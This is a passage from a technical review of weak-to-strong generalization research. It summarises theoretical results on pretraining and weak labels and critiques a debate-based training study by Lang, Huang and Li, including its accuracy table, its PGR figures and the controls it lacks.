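In Yao and colleagues' model, the correct answer depends on one hidden direction in a *d*-dimensional space, and learning the task means finding that direction. The supervisor has a rough estimate of it. Yao and colleagues represent pretraining with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which unlabelled data vary most.

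Without pretraining, the student starts in a random direction. In 10,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has an overlap of only about 0.01 with the right one, where 1 is a perfect match. If the task is hard enough and the number of examples is proportional to the dimension *d*, training makes almost no progress from there, even with correct labels. The ceiling model therefore fails too and does worse than the weak supervisor.

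With pretraining, the student can start inside a region around the right direction. Yao and colleagues prove that it will then very probably stay there. After T steps, its expected squared distance from the right direction is at most

(1 − r)ᵀ × (2 − 2τ) + [1 − (1 − r)ᵀ] × (7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²)

plus a term that vanishes as *d* grows. Here τ is the overlap at the edge of the region, and r = δμ/d is a small rate of progress. The first part reflects the starting distance and fades with training. The second part remains, and grows with the step size δ, the noise in training G and the bias φ in the weak labels. A larger μ, which measures how strongly the task pulls the student towards the right direction, makes it smaller.

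The proof relies heavily on its assumptions. The unlabelled data must have a clear main direction that is already close to the one the task needs. The weak labels can't be too biased, and the steps must be small. In the researchers' examples, the proof is certain to hold only within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the right direction, although in simulations the region reached about 50 degrees. The formula also sets only an upper limit on the student's error, so it guarantees that the student is better than the supervisor only if the supervisor's error is larger than that limit.

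Yao and colleagues describe pretraining as essential to weak-to-strong generalization, but they acknowledge that other theoretical work shows the same effect without it, for instance through strong regularization, which keeps a student from fitting its labels too closely. They claim that pretraining is the mechanism that matters for language models.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) assumes that the strong model starts with a little less knowledge. Pretraining has narrowed the search to a space of *s* dimensions but hasn't identified the right direction within it. The paper proves that training on weak labels finds that direction with about s^(3/2) examples, however large the full space is. If the full space has 10,000 dimensions and the smaller one has 100, the strong model needs about 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For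 one of the simplest tasks the proof allows, the paper's guarantee for training the weak supervisor needs about ten billion.

They also prove that the student keeps its other skills under certain conditions, whereas ordinary training on the target task can damage related ones. The proof relies on normally distributed data, a simple two-layer network and a particular transformation of the weak labels, and they tested it only on synthetic data. It shows that imperfect labels can be enough to find something the student partly knows. It doesn't show that the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor on the target task, because the accuracy it guarantees can't exceed the supervisor's.

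*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) extends this reasoning to methods with no outside labels, including the one by Wen and colleagues and some forms of debate. It proves that a model can improve itself when its pretrained expectations closely approximate the process that generated the data. The guarantee doesn't apply to tasks where those expectations are badly wrong.

None of these proofs shows how far leakage has inflated the experimental results. They assume that the strong model has useful pretrained knowledge, and the mathematics is the same whether that knowledge came from people's answers to similar questions or from somewhere else.

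### When the supervisor reads a debate

Some researchers combine weak-to-strong training with debate, which lets the strong model's knowledge enter by another route. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this in three steps:

1. Two copies of Qwen-14B argued over whether an answer was correct, for three turns.
2. Qwen-7B trained on true labels, with the debate attached to each question. The researchers trained four of these supervisors, each on a different set of debates.
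3. The four supervisors labelled new examples, and Qwen-14B trained on the average of their predictions.

The tasks were science questions (SciQ), questions about Wikipedia articles (BoolQ), commonsense reading questions (CosmosQA) and people's preferences between chatbot replies (AnthropicHH). The table shows the accuracy of the Qwen-14B student in every row except the first and last.

| Supervision | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
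|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's own accuracy, no debate | 90.0% | 86.0% | 87.5% | 48.8% |
| Supervisor without debate | 91.5% | 88.0% | 88.2% | 49.5% |
| Consultancy | 91.5% | 87.8% | 88.3% | 49.3% |
| One supervisor with debates | 91.7% | 88.2% | 88.4% | 49.5% |
| Four supervisors, same debates | 91.8% | 88.3% | 88.4% | 49.7% |
| Four supervisors, different debates | 92.6% | 88.7% | 88.8% | 50.2% |
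| Ceiling trained on true labels | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.8% | 50.8% |

The full method beats ordinary weak-to-strong training by about 0.8 points on average. With a single supervisor, debate adds only about 0.15 points. Most of the gain comes from averaging four supervisors given different debates, so that part could come from drawing more samples from the strong model.

PGR makes the gains look much larger. On SciQ, an improvement of 1.1 points raises PGR from 44% to 76%. On AnthropicHH, the full method has a PGR of 70%, but the ceiling model scores only 50.8% on a yes/no task where guessing gives about 50%. There is almost no gap to recover, so the 70% reflects differences between models that are all close to guessing.

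The PGR calculation also uses the supervisor's accuracy without debate as its lower reference. Lang and colleagues don't report how accurate the supervisors were after reading the debates. If those supervisors scored 93% on SciQ, the student's 92.6% would be slightly below their accuracy, and the gain would come from better labels rather than weak-to-strong generalization.

The comparison with consultancy doesn't isolate the effect of debate either. The consultant spoke once, for a randomly chosen answer, while the debaters had three turns and covered both answers. The paper doesn't make clear whether consultancy also had four supervisors. Double consultancy, which presents a separate case for each answer, would control for the extra information. If the two cases together were as long as a debate, and four supervisors each read a different pair, any remaining advantage for debate would have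 to come from the debaters' replies to each other.

Two controls that need fewer resources would show where the rest of the gain comes from. One would give the supervisors only the strong model's verdict, to measure how much they benefit from being told an answer. The other would leave out the supervisors and train Qwen-14B on its own labels, as Wen and colleagues did. Qwen-14B both writes the debates and later learns from the supervisors' labels, so those labels may partly reflect what it already knew.

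Other combined methods need the same controls. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), a forerunner of this design, two other models debate each SciQ answer, and the weak teacher reads their final explanations before labelling it. In *Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Li et al., 2025), the strong model writes a small decision tree about each example, and the weak model picks the parts to use for its label. In both, the supervisor gets information from a more knowledgeable model, so better labels don't show that the debate or decision-tree format mattered.

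*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) takes the opposite approach and has the strong model decide whether it needs a weak label. This makes the strong model's prior knowledge an explicit part of the method, but also gives the supervisor less influence wherever that model is confident, including where it is wrong.
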